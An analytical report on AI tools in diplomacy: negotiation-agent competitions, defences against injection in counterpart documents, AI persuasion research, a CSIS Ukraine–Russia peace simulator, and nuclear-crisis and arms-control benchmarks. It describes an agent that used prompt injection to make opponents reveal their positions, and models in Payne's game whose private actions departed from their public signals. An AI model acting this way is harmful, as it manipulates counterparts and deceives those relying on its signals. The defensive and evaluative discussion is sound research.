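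The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, and whenever they then offered less than they had revealed, it pressed them by asking "how am I supposed to do that?" The opposing agents' ratings of their experience with it were in the bottom 4% of the competition. Human ratings of the agents correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings from other agents, so people might dislike this treatment too.

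The best agent overall prepared in detail before negotiating. Its instructions required it to set out its goals, the value of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and included safeguards to keep this analysis from the counterpart. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for the counterpart's satisfaction. Careful preparation therefore worked nearly as well as injection for claiming value, and it did not cause the same resentment.

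All the agents shared one fairly weak model, so a command that worked on one was likely to work on many. Delegations will use a variety of models, so attacks should succeed less uniformly, at least while each delegation keeps its choice of model secret.

### Keeping a counterpart's commands out of the advice

An assistant is exposed to injection whenever it reads a document the other side wrote. In the fisheries talks, the fishing state could hide an instruction in an annex for any AI reader to recommend accepting 65,000 tonnes. Developers train models to prioritize the ministry's instructions over text in such documents, but a well-written command can sometimes overcome this learned tendency.

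A stronger defence is to separate the model that reads the other side's documents from the one that gives advice. The reading model has no access to the mandate and can only fill in a form, for example with an article number, a subject and a tonnage. Ordinary software checks that the tonnage is a number and passes the form to the advising model. The advising model never sees the annex, and the form has no field that could carry the hidden command.

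Having one model read a document and fill in a form for a second, advising model works less well for treaty language than for figures. If the form has a space for proposed wording, a command in the document can reach the advising model through it. Without that space, the advising model cannot assess a phrase like "rightful allocation". The reading model can also be tricked into entering the wrong number, so an official has to compare the form with the original.

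Separation also does not protect against lies or insincere apologies, because these are ordinary content that an assistant is supposed to read. The best protection against them is to have the assistant judge the other government by its record of kept and broken commitments and give little weight to its tone.

### When a model persuades the diplomat

A counterpart can also use a model to influence the diplomat directly, for instance by offering a chatbot that explains its proposal. This need not be improper, since a sound argument about fish stocks ought to influence a delegation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The two can be hard to tell apart during a conversation.

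*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy questions. The table gives the change in people's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
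| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's main advantage was volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Limiting the AI to human length and speed eliminated its lead over the coached debaters and reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

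Unlike the survey participants in these experiments, diplomats know the subject, have instructions, and expect the other side to argue its case. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this helps little if a delegate has already made a concession, because withdrawing it can do more harm than the concession itself.

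People may also argue less with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI raised fewer objections and changed their views more. The evidence is mixed, since earlier research on conspiracy beliefs found that people were persuaded to a similar degree whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

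Covert persuasion over a long period had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the strong results from studies have not carried over to the real world. Negotiators differ in that they might discuss their subject, such as a fisheries treaty, with an assistant every day, while an economic policy may seldom come up in ordinary use.

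### Warnings and slower exchanges

A simple warning helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that developers and users can instruct models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. This warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

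The effect of a warning label depends on what it discloses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels on 1,500 British adults. A persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent notice that it was AI, which nearly everyone had already realised. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's purpose and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. A rule that delegations must declare their use of AI would therefore do little by itself to protect the other side.

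Warnings may be less effective on questions of fact. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. The AI in that study was arguing against false beliefs, so resisting it would have been a mistake. The finding may still be relevant to treaty negotiations, which also involve factual claims, such as those about fish stocks or rainfall. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to disclosures, and that whoever deploys a chatbot can lie about its purpose.

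Even a good warning removed only about half of the effect, so a delegation should also change how it receives arguments. It can decline to chat with the other side's system and ask for the arguments in writing instead. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models. Written arguments also give specialists time to check each claim before anyone responds. If they run to hundreds of pages, the delegation may want its own assistant to summarise them, which brings back the risk of injection.

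### Advice slanted by the builder

The company that builds a model, or the contractor that configures it, can influence a delegation without sending it any messages. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides in a dispute use the same few systems, power may shift to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

Instructions that the user never sees can greatly change a model's advice. For games of Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues rewrote their instructions to Devstral-Small to favour attack, telling it among other things that holding a position never wins. Its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. Similar wording helped in the game but could make a treaty assistant recommend rejecting reasonable offers, and a diplomat would see only the confident recommendation.

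Suppliers' choices also affect how readily a model misleads people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. People who talked to the misleading version rated it as more informative. An instruction to give only accurate information greatly reduced the harm, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

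None of these studies found a supplier slanting advice to a government. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had only a small effect, which is somewhat reassuring, but a slanted assistant could mislead a diplomat without changing their opinions. It could leave one unfavourable clause out of a summary, and the diplomat would have no reason to look for it.

A ministry can require access to all the instructions the model receives besides those from its own staff, and forbid changes to them during a negotiation. It can also test for bias by giving the assistant the same invented case twice, with only the countries' names swapped. Officials should repeat each version several times, because a model's answers also vary by chance. If the assistant consistently advises the coastal state to settle at 45,000 tonnes in one version and 55,000 in the other, the names have affected the advice, and officials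 can ask whether anything in the two countries' records justifies the difference.

This test would miss a slant that appears only in a particular real negotiation. To catch such a slant, the ministry could ask models from two unrelated suppliers the real question and have an official examine any disagreement. The models may still share a bias from similar training data, and the ministry would have to trust a second company with its question.

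## A simulator for a Ukraine–Russia peace agreement

Real negotiations have no scoring system like the one in the game Diplomacy, so a tool that rates draft treaty terms has to take its numbers from somebody's judgment. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has built such a tool for the war between Russia and Ukraine. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* combines studies of the war with an online simulator in which anyone can put together a draft agreement and see how four parties might receive it. It is the best-documented public tool aimed at a real negotiation, although CSIS does not report that any delegation has used it.

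### Where the scores come from

The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* draws on peace proposals published since January 2024, including Ukraine's Peace Formula and plans from experts and third countries. It uses "AI-assisted content analysis" to reduce these to 20 negotiating items, which it sorts into four categories, shown here in shortened form.

| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| Territory and sovereignty | Return of the part of Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine occupied; Russian control of all land occupied as of 2025; Russian control of Zaporizhzhia, Kherson and land occupied before 2022; international recognition of occupied land as Russian |
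| Security | Ukraine gives up joining NATO; Ukraine joins NATO; binding defence agreements with Western states; limits on Ukraine's forces and weapons; growth of Ukraine's defence industry; a modern Ukrainian army that can operate with NATO; peacekeepers and demilitarised zones |
| Economy | Easing sanctions; keeping sanctions tight; returning frozen assets to Russia; using frozen assets to rebuild Ukraine; Russian gas to Europe through Ukraine; Western companies' use of Ukrainian resources |
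| Justice | War crimes trials; return of deported Ukrainians, including children; elections in Ukraine before a settlement |

Policy specialists and people close to the talks then gave each item two scores from 0 to 10 for each party: Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. The satisfaction score measures how well the item serves the party's core interests, and the negotiability score measures how willing the party is to compromise on it.

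Experts use such scales differently, so the researchers combined the answers with Bayesian item response theory. This statistical method assumes that each rating reflects both the item's underlying value and the expert's rating habits, and it estimates the two together. If one expert scores everything two points above the others, the method can discount most of the excess. It cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share, such as misjudging what the Kremlin would accept.

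Each party also has a minimum threshold, the level of satisfaction below which it would probably abandon the talks. CSIS estimated these reservation points from each side's best alternative to an agreement, but it does not publish the calculation or the number of experts.

As a user adds items to a draft, symbols show which parties support each item, oppose it or would negotiate on it. A chart compares each party's satisfaction with its threshold. If a party is below its threshold, an "Optimize Draft" button highlights items on which several parties are fairly satisfied and flexible.

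The published method does not use a language model to produce any of these scores. But Benjamin Jensen, the lab's director, said in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* that the researchers started by training an AI model on hundreds of peace treaties and news articles. That fits the lab's related studies better than the simulator, and readers who think the scores come from hundreds of treaties will trust them for the wrong reason.

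### A package that passes

Suppose a user drafts a package of three items. The satisfaction scores below are invented, and the example uses a simple average because CSIS does not publish its rule for combining items.

| | Ukraine | Russia | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine gives up joining NATO | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Binding defence agreements with Western states | 9 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
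| Russian gas to Europe through Ukraine | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| **Average** | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Minimum threshold** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

All four parties score above their thresholds, so the package passes. If the user adds limits on Ukraine's forces, which score 0 for Ukraine, the Ukrainian average falls to 4.0 and the package fails.

Suppose that Russia's leaders privately expect to win more by fighting and would reject anything below 7. The experts set the threshold at 5 because they had only public statements and economic data. The simulator still shows the three-item package as acceptable to Russia, but the Russian delegation rejects it. The user gets no warning, because the threshold is one of the tool's inputs.

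Averaging can hide a veto as well. In the average, Russia's 9 on NATO makes up for its 2 on defence agreements, but if the Russian mandate rules out such agreements, no concession elsewhere will make the deal acceptable. Scoring each item separately also misses how the items affect each other's value. Ukraine might agree to stay out of NATO if it has a strong army and binding guarantees, and refuse if it has neither.

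A careful user would therefore test a range of thresholds. The package passes for any Russian threshold up to 6. If the experts' estimates were spread evenly from 4 to 8, the package would fail for half of them, and the tool should report the result as uncertain. Small doubts about each party also add up. If each of the four passes had an 80% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all four were right would be 41%.

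### What the language models produced

The lab did use a language model on past treaties in CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, published in February 2025. The researchers loaded the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, along with 79 news articles about possible talks, into Donovan, a data analysis platform made by Scale AI. The model answered from passages that Donovan retrieved, as a ministry's assistant would answer from the ministry's files. They first asked the model about common features of past agreements, then about the positions in the articles and the likely obstacles, and finally asked it for three draft agreements.

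The "minimalist" draft required Russia to withdraw its forces, which may be the hardest term to obtain. The most ambitious draft committed Russia and Ukraine to a mutual defence pact. The sample may help explain this, since most wars in those years were civil wars, and former enemies in a civil war often have to share an army afterwards. When the researchers asked for a draft closer to Ukraine's interests, the model dropped the pact and made Ukraine non-aligned but free to join NATO later. CSIS acknowledges that it is unclear how these two terms could be compatible.

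In October 2025 the lab had GPT-4o-mini play various national leaders and answer survey questions, drawing mostly on news articles. For this exercise, part of CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, it asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers. This reduces random variation but not bias. If single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.06. But if the model misjudges Moscow's position by 3 points, the average will still be off by about 3.

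The human experts thought the most likely outcome was a "managed freeze", in which fighting stops along the current line, nobody legally recognises Russia's gains, and Ukraine's NATO membership is off the table for now. The model's output matched their view on recognition and NATO. It rated Moscow as much less flexible on Ukrainian rearmament than the experts did, and Western access to Ukraine's resources as close to a red line. The overlap between the model's output and the experts' views is weaker support than it looks, because the news articles the model relied on probably reflect much of the same expert opinion.

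### The US peace plan of November 2025

A month later, CSIS had a real proposal to assess, President Trump's peace plan. The plan would have recognised Crimea and the Donbas region as Russian and frozen the lines in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. It also capped Ukraine's forces at 600,000, granted a full amnesty and called for elections within 100 days. CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* matched the plan's provisions to the survey items they most resembled.

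The experts gave better scores to the plan's economic provisions. All four parties scored reasonably well on gas transit and were open to negotiating it, and Western investment in reconstruction also looked promising. CSIS expected the plan to fail over territory, limits on Ukraine's army and the amnesty. Ukraine's satisfaction score on the army limits was close to zero.

The matching was loose in places. The survey item on the army does not specify a number, so a cap of 100,000 would get the same score as one of 600,000. CSIS says the higher cap could still leave Ukraine with one of the world's ten largest militaries. The simulator's election item concerns a vote before any settlement, which is not quite what the plan proposed.

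CSIS also reran the survey with a language model as the judge. The model's answers broadly matched the experts' on what would make the plan fail, but they were much less favorable to sanctions relief and suggested more room to bargain over NATO. They were also very positive about Western investment in Ukrainian resources, although GPT-4o-mini's answers in October had described access to those resources as nearly a red line. The October result concerned Moscow's view and the later one may combine several parties' views, so the two might be compatible. CSIS does not discuss the difference, and a delegation that relied on both results would need an explanation.

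### What later events show

A year later there was still no settlement. The latest talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States, in Abu Dhabi on 10–11 November 2026, produced a large prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire, territory or long-term security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). This fits CSIS's forecast about territory, which anyone following the war could have made without a survey. The 20 items do not include prisoner exchanges, the one thing the two sides agreed on.

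CSIS's forecast about Russia looks worse. It saw a high probability that Moscow would accept the plan's initial terms, which it described as a strategic victory for Russia. But Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) cites a source close to the Ukrainian president's office who said Russia was still demanding recognition of its control over the occupied regions, including land it had not captured. The plan would have frozen the lines in two of those regions. This is imperfect evidence against the forecast, because the source speaks for one side and the parties never concluded the plan. If the account is right, CSIS underestimated the minimum Russia would accept, the same error as in the three-item package.

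Ukraine has been more open than Russia to the freeze that the experts predicted. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* that President Zelenskyy is ready to stop the war along the present line. Putin told a Russian interviewer in October that talks should settle security questions permanently rather than through a pause in the fighting.

The forecast about NATO has mostly held. In October, Meduza described the outline of a new US plan in which Ukraine would give up its NATO bid in return for investment and EU membership. In November, however, Zelenskyy said American negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas in exchange for joining NATO. He said nobody had raised the idea before, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026). YAC News' *U.S. sought Donbas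 withdrawal for NATO seat, Zelenskyy says* (2026) adds that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, privately called membership unrealistic. A user could build this trade in the simulator, but would have had no reason to try if they took the forecast as settled.

The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026) describes another American proposal, which would move the borders of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions so that Putin could claim all of Donbas on paper while Ukraine kept the cities it holds. Like "rightful allocation" in the treaty between Israel and Jordan, this would let each government describe the result in its own way. The simulator has no item for the proposal, and it cannot suggest this kind of solution because it uses a fixed list drawn from earlier proposals.

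### Speed and memory against false confidence

Mark Freeman, who directs the Institute for Integrated Transitions in Spain, told Michigan Public that the time in which negotiation can help is often very short, and that quick framework agreements, with the details left for later, have often worked better than long comprehensive talks. He thinks AI could make them quicker still. According to CSIS, a model can compare hundreds of past agreements and generate several versions of a deal, which helps negotiators weigh trade-offs and anticipate counteroffers. It might find, for example, a monitoring arrangement from a treaty signed 25 years ago that a tired delegation could easily overlook. Users of the simulator must also state what they think each side wants, and colleagues can then challenge the estimate.

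These benefits depend on knowing what the parties want, and governments conceal that. Stefan Heumann, of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, doubts that AI can solve the lack of information about closed societies such as Russia. Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that the United States publishes far more than its adversaries. A tool built on public sources would therefore tend to estimate Washington's limits better than Moscow's, and Moscow could use it too. In Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*, a developer of negotiation tools lists deliberate misrepresentation by the parties as an open technical problem.

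The 333 past agreements are also a selected sample, because they exclude drafts that failed. Suppose 80% of the agreements provide for outside monitors. A model's output would list monitoring as a common feature of peace deals, but if 80% of the failed drafts had it too, there would be no evidence that monitoring helped the parties agree.

CSIS wants to find agreements that last, but the satisfaction score measures only how well the terms suit a party when it signs. CSIS itself says that peace deals tend to fail because neither side can be sure the other will not rearm and attack again. It reports that most ceasefires have minor failures within 10 days, and that larger failures tend to come after 65 to 193 days. A party that plans to break a deal may be very satisfied with its terms, so a score above the threshold could even be a bad sign.

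### What mediators need

*AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop that CSIS held with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The mediators struggled most with the number of parties and the scattered information about them. Their teams are often small and lack secure analytical support. AI could help them with translation, summaries and scenarios, but the mediators worried about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025) likewise presents AI as an aid to human-led conflict resolution.

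Neutrality would be a problem for Strategic Headwinds itself. The Pentagon's AI office funds the Futures Lab's work on AI in diplomacy, and the lab's February 2025 study advises users to phrase their questions so that the answers match Ukraine's core interests. This is reasonable advice for a government that supports Ukraine, but a mediator who used the same tool would struggle to persuade the Russian delegation that the tool was impartial. One remedy is to let each party inspect the items and instructions beforehand and propose changes.

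Whoever controls the simulator also decides who sees the results. If a mediator showed both delegations a chart with Ukraine well above its threshold, Russia could use it to argue for more. Atalan and colleagues want mediators to run the tools themselves. They recommend training, operating rules, tests designed for mediation and a small pilot of a scenario simulator. In the pilot, a mediator could replace the experts' guesses with what the parties had said in private. This would probably make the scores more accurate, but the file would then contain both sides' real limits.

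## Advice in simulated crises and arms-control decisions

The CSIS simulator takes its scores from experts, but a delegation can also ask a language model directly whether to sign a treaty, make a concession or answer a threat. Most tests of such advice use invented military crises, in which the main danger is escalation. A 2026 benchmark added questions about joining arms-control agreements, which are closer to a treaty negotiator's work.

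### The first wargames

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises a wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, a single model played eight nations. Each turn, it chose up to three actions per nation from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear launch. All five models tested escalated in hard-to-predict ways, sometimes as far as nuclear use. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only model not trained on human feedback.

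In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario.

The CSIS lab that built the peace simulator then tested single decisions with its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which gave seven models 400 invented scenarios. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) report that a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

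### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

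The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions had a value of 0, and a limited tactical nuclear strike 450. The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

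| Model | Actions that matched the signal | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The win columns leave out the three games in which a model played itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a slightly lower step one time and a much lower step the other. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

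### Signals and deception

Payne treats the gaps between signals and actions as evidence of deception. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when stakes were low and exploiting it later. Some of the models' private notes partly support this interpretation, since they discuss how to exploit the other side's misreading of a signal. Cicero's conduct in Diplomacy raised similar questions.

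The percentages are harder to interpret. An action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal. At the bottom of the ladder, a border incursion (50) therefore matched a signal of formal protest (3). Most of the nuclear steps are at least 75 points apart, so an action just one step above the signal usually counted as a mismatch there. At least one recorded gap between signal and action also includes an accident.

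Under the rules in the paper's appendix, each side saw the other's signal only after both had moved, so a false signal could build or damage a reputation but could not mislead the opponent about that turn. The more useful result for a delegation is that a model's announced plan did not reliably predict its next step, especially with Gemini.

### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of games without one, where opponents learned that they could pressure it. In one scenario, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike, and won by launching one.

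Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models' state or government also faced destruction, which could explain some of the aggression. The mineral scenario had a deadline without that threat, so the deadline probably had some effect of its own.

Treaty conferences often end in a late session before a fixed closing date. An assistant might recommend a riskier move that night than it did a week earlier on the same clause, only because the question now includes the deadline. A delegation can check for this by asking again without the deadline.

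### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The models never picked one in about 650 choices, even when they were losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make it hard for models to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The side that took the higher action gained territory, so a side that conceded lost more territory than one that stood still. Several briefings also included warnings to leaders that backing down would lose them allies or invite new challenges. A game could end in conquest, surrender or mutual destruction, or at the turn limit, but not in an agreement.

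The finding also depends on how Payne classified the options. Models chose to return all their forces to their original positions 45 times. Payne counted this as the status quo, although an invading state that sends its army home has withdrawn in the ordinary sense.

The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would give up a point in a treaty that benefits both sides. It does suggest that an assistant told to win a contest may never propose a concession, so a ministry's instructions for treaty talks should explain what an agreement is worth and what the government could give up to get one.

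### Whether to join an arms-control treaty

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models about treaties directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 25 of them on arms control. The team varied the state that the model was advising and added framing sentences, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, randomizing the order of the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures what models tend to recommend and how consistently.

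In one scenario, environmental and health groups want a nuclear power to join a treaty that bans further nuclear tests. Officials in the country's weapons programme warn that a ban could hinder the arsenal's development. The model has to recommend whether to join.

| Model | Declined to cooperate | All five answers agreed | Advantage of the option listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 77% | 2 points |
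| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 86% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 75% | 9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 57% | 5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 63% | 27 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48% | 49% | 31 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 63% | 24 points |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 41% | 48% | 19 points |

Two governments asking the same question could therefore get opposite advice because they had bought different models. Even a single model often gave inconsistent answers. Across all eight models, a model's five answers agreed on only 65% of the arms-control prompts.

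The last column is calculated from the published figures. If a model picks the second-listed option with probability $s$ when the order is random, listing an option second raises its chance of selection by $2s - 1$. Llama picked the second option 65.3% of the time, so the advantage is $2 \times 0.653 - 1 = 0.31$, or 31 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not consider these order effects a major concern, which is reasonable for their averages because random ordering evens the effects out. But a delegation that asks once sees only one order, and with Llama or GPT-5.2, listing "join" second could change the advice.

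### Cooperation with conditions

A choice between joining and declining leaves out most of what negotiators do. To see how much this mattered, Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option and asked any model that chose it to describe an alternative. On the arms-control prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

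These 24 answers cover only three scenarios, but they suggest that some of the models counted as refusing objected to the terms on offer and would have supported a revised treaty. A delegation still drafting the text can turn a model's condition, such as stronger inspections, into a proposal. But a government deciding whether to join a finished treaty may have to accept or reject it as written.

The prompts' wording may also have raised the refusal rates. Every arms-control prompt included a sentence giving a local official's view. In the published test-ban example, this sentence warns that a ban could give rival states an advantage. Jensen and colleagues did not test a version without such a sentence, so the number of refusals it caused is unknown. The options also included reasons, so in the test-ban example a model could recommend joining only "due to domestic pressures", even if there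 was a better reason to join.

### How crisis advice changes with the state

Half of the scenarios concern escalation and offer five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The models picked one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers.

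A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed on only 43% of prompts. On 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of prompts, so an adviser who asked it only once could easily have missed that another run might give very different advice.

A model's caution in a crisis did not predict whether it would support arms control. Claude never chose nuclear use, but it declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini recommended against escalation more often than any other model, yet it turned down arms control 69% of the time. A ministry that tested an assistant only on crises would therefore learn little about its advice on treaties.

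Changing which state the models advised had a larger effect than adding a sentence about an existential threat and a nuclear strike. The table gives averages across the eight models.

| State being advised | Nuclear threat or use in a crisis | Declined arms-control cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31% | 82% |
| Pakistan | 20% | 75% |
| Russia | 17% | 65% |
| France | 17% | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 59% |
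| China | 12% | 63% |
| India | 11% | 74% |
| Israel | 11% | 81% |
| United States | 10% | 60% |

Jensen and colleagues warn against calling these differences bias, since states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In the "none of the above" check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Good advice should take such policies into account.

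But a model's answers could also reflect a country's reputation, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between the two explanations. GLM recommended a nuclear option in 55% of its answers for North Korea and 13% for the United States. A delegation that had such a model play North Korea to predict its response might prepare for an unlikely threat. In the 2025 benchmark, models had been most aggressive when acting as the United States or Britain, so the pattern also depends on the models and the questions.

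### National bias in models

Measuring bias in a model's answers requires a record to compare them with. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) used 722 UN Security Council records to test four models on the Council's five permanent members. They conclude that the models are generally biased in favour of the United States, Britain and France and against China and Russia.

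Their most convincing test compares simulated votes with real ones. A model voted on behalf of each country on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. A country's score rose by 1 each time the model voted for a draft the country had voted against, and fell by 1 for the opposite error. Errors involving an abstention counted for half a point. A positive total means the model made the country look more supportive than it was.

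| Country | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |

All four models made the three Western members look too cooperative. Only GPT-4o-mini made both China and Russia look much more hostile than their records suggest. A delegation using such an assistant to count votes might put forward a draft because the assistant wrongly predicted American support.

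Two of the other tests are weaker evidence. In one, Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked who had probably cast it. Mistral named Russia in almost 90% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini named the United States most often. Choi and colleagues count any country named as bias, because nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But the models had been told there was a veto, and a well-informed diplomat told the same thing might also guess Russia, which has used its veto often.

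In another test, models ranked the five countries by their contribution to topics such as human rights. Choi and colleagues compared the answers with a ranking they derived from voting records, which put China first in six of seven categories. In those six, a model could only rank China first or too low, so any error in China's rank would look like bias against China.

Other studies suggest that no single correction would work for every task. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models voted as delegates on 5,602 UN General Assembly roll calls from 1946 to 2012. All except Gemini tended to disagree with China and North Korea. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests in which a user from one country targets another. Models leaned against the United States in two types of request and in its favour in a third. An instruction to favour the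 United States less would make some of those answers more biased.

### Changing the instructions or the language

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because simple instructions can reduce escalation. They reran part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Action scores ranged from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

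| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Writing a plan that weighs goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Writing down ideas for de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

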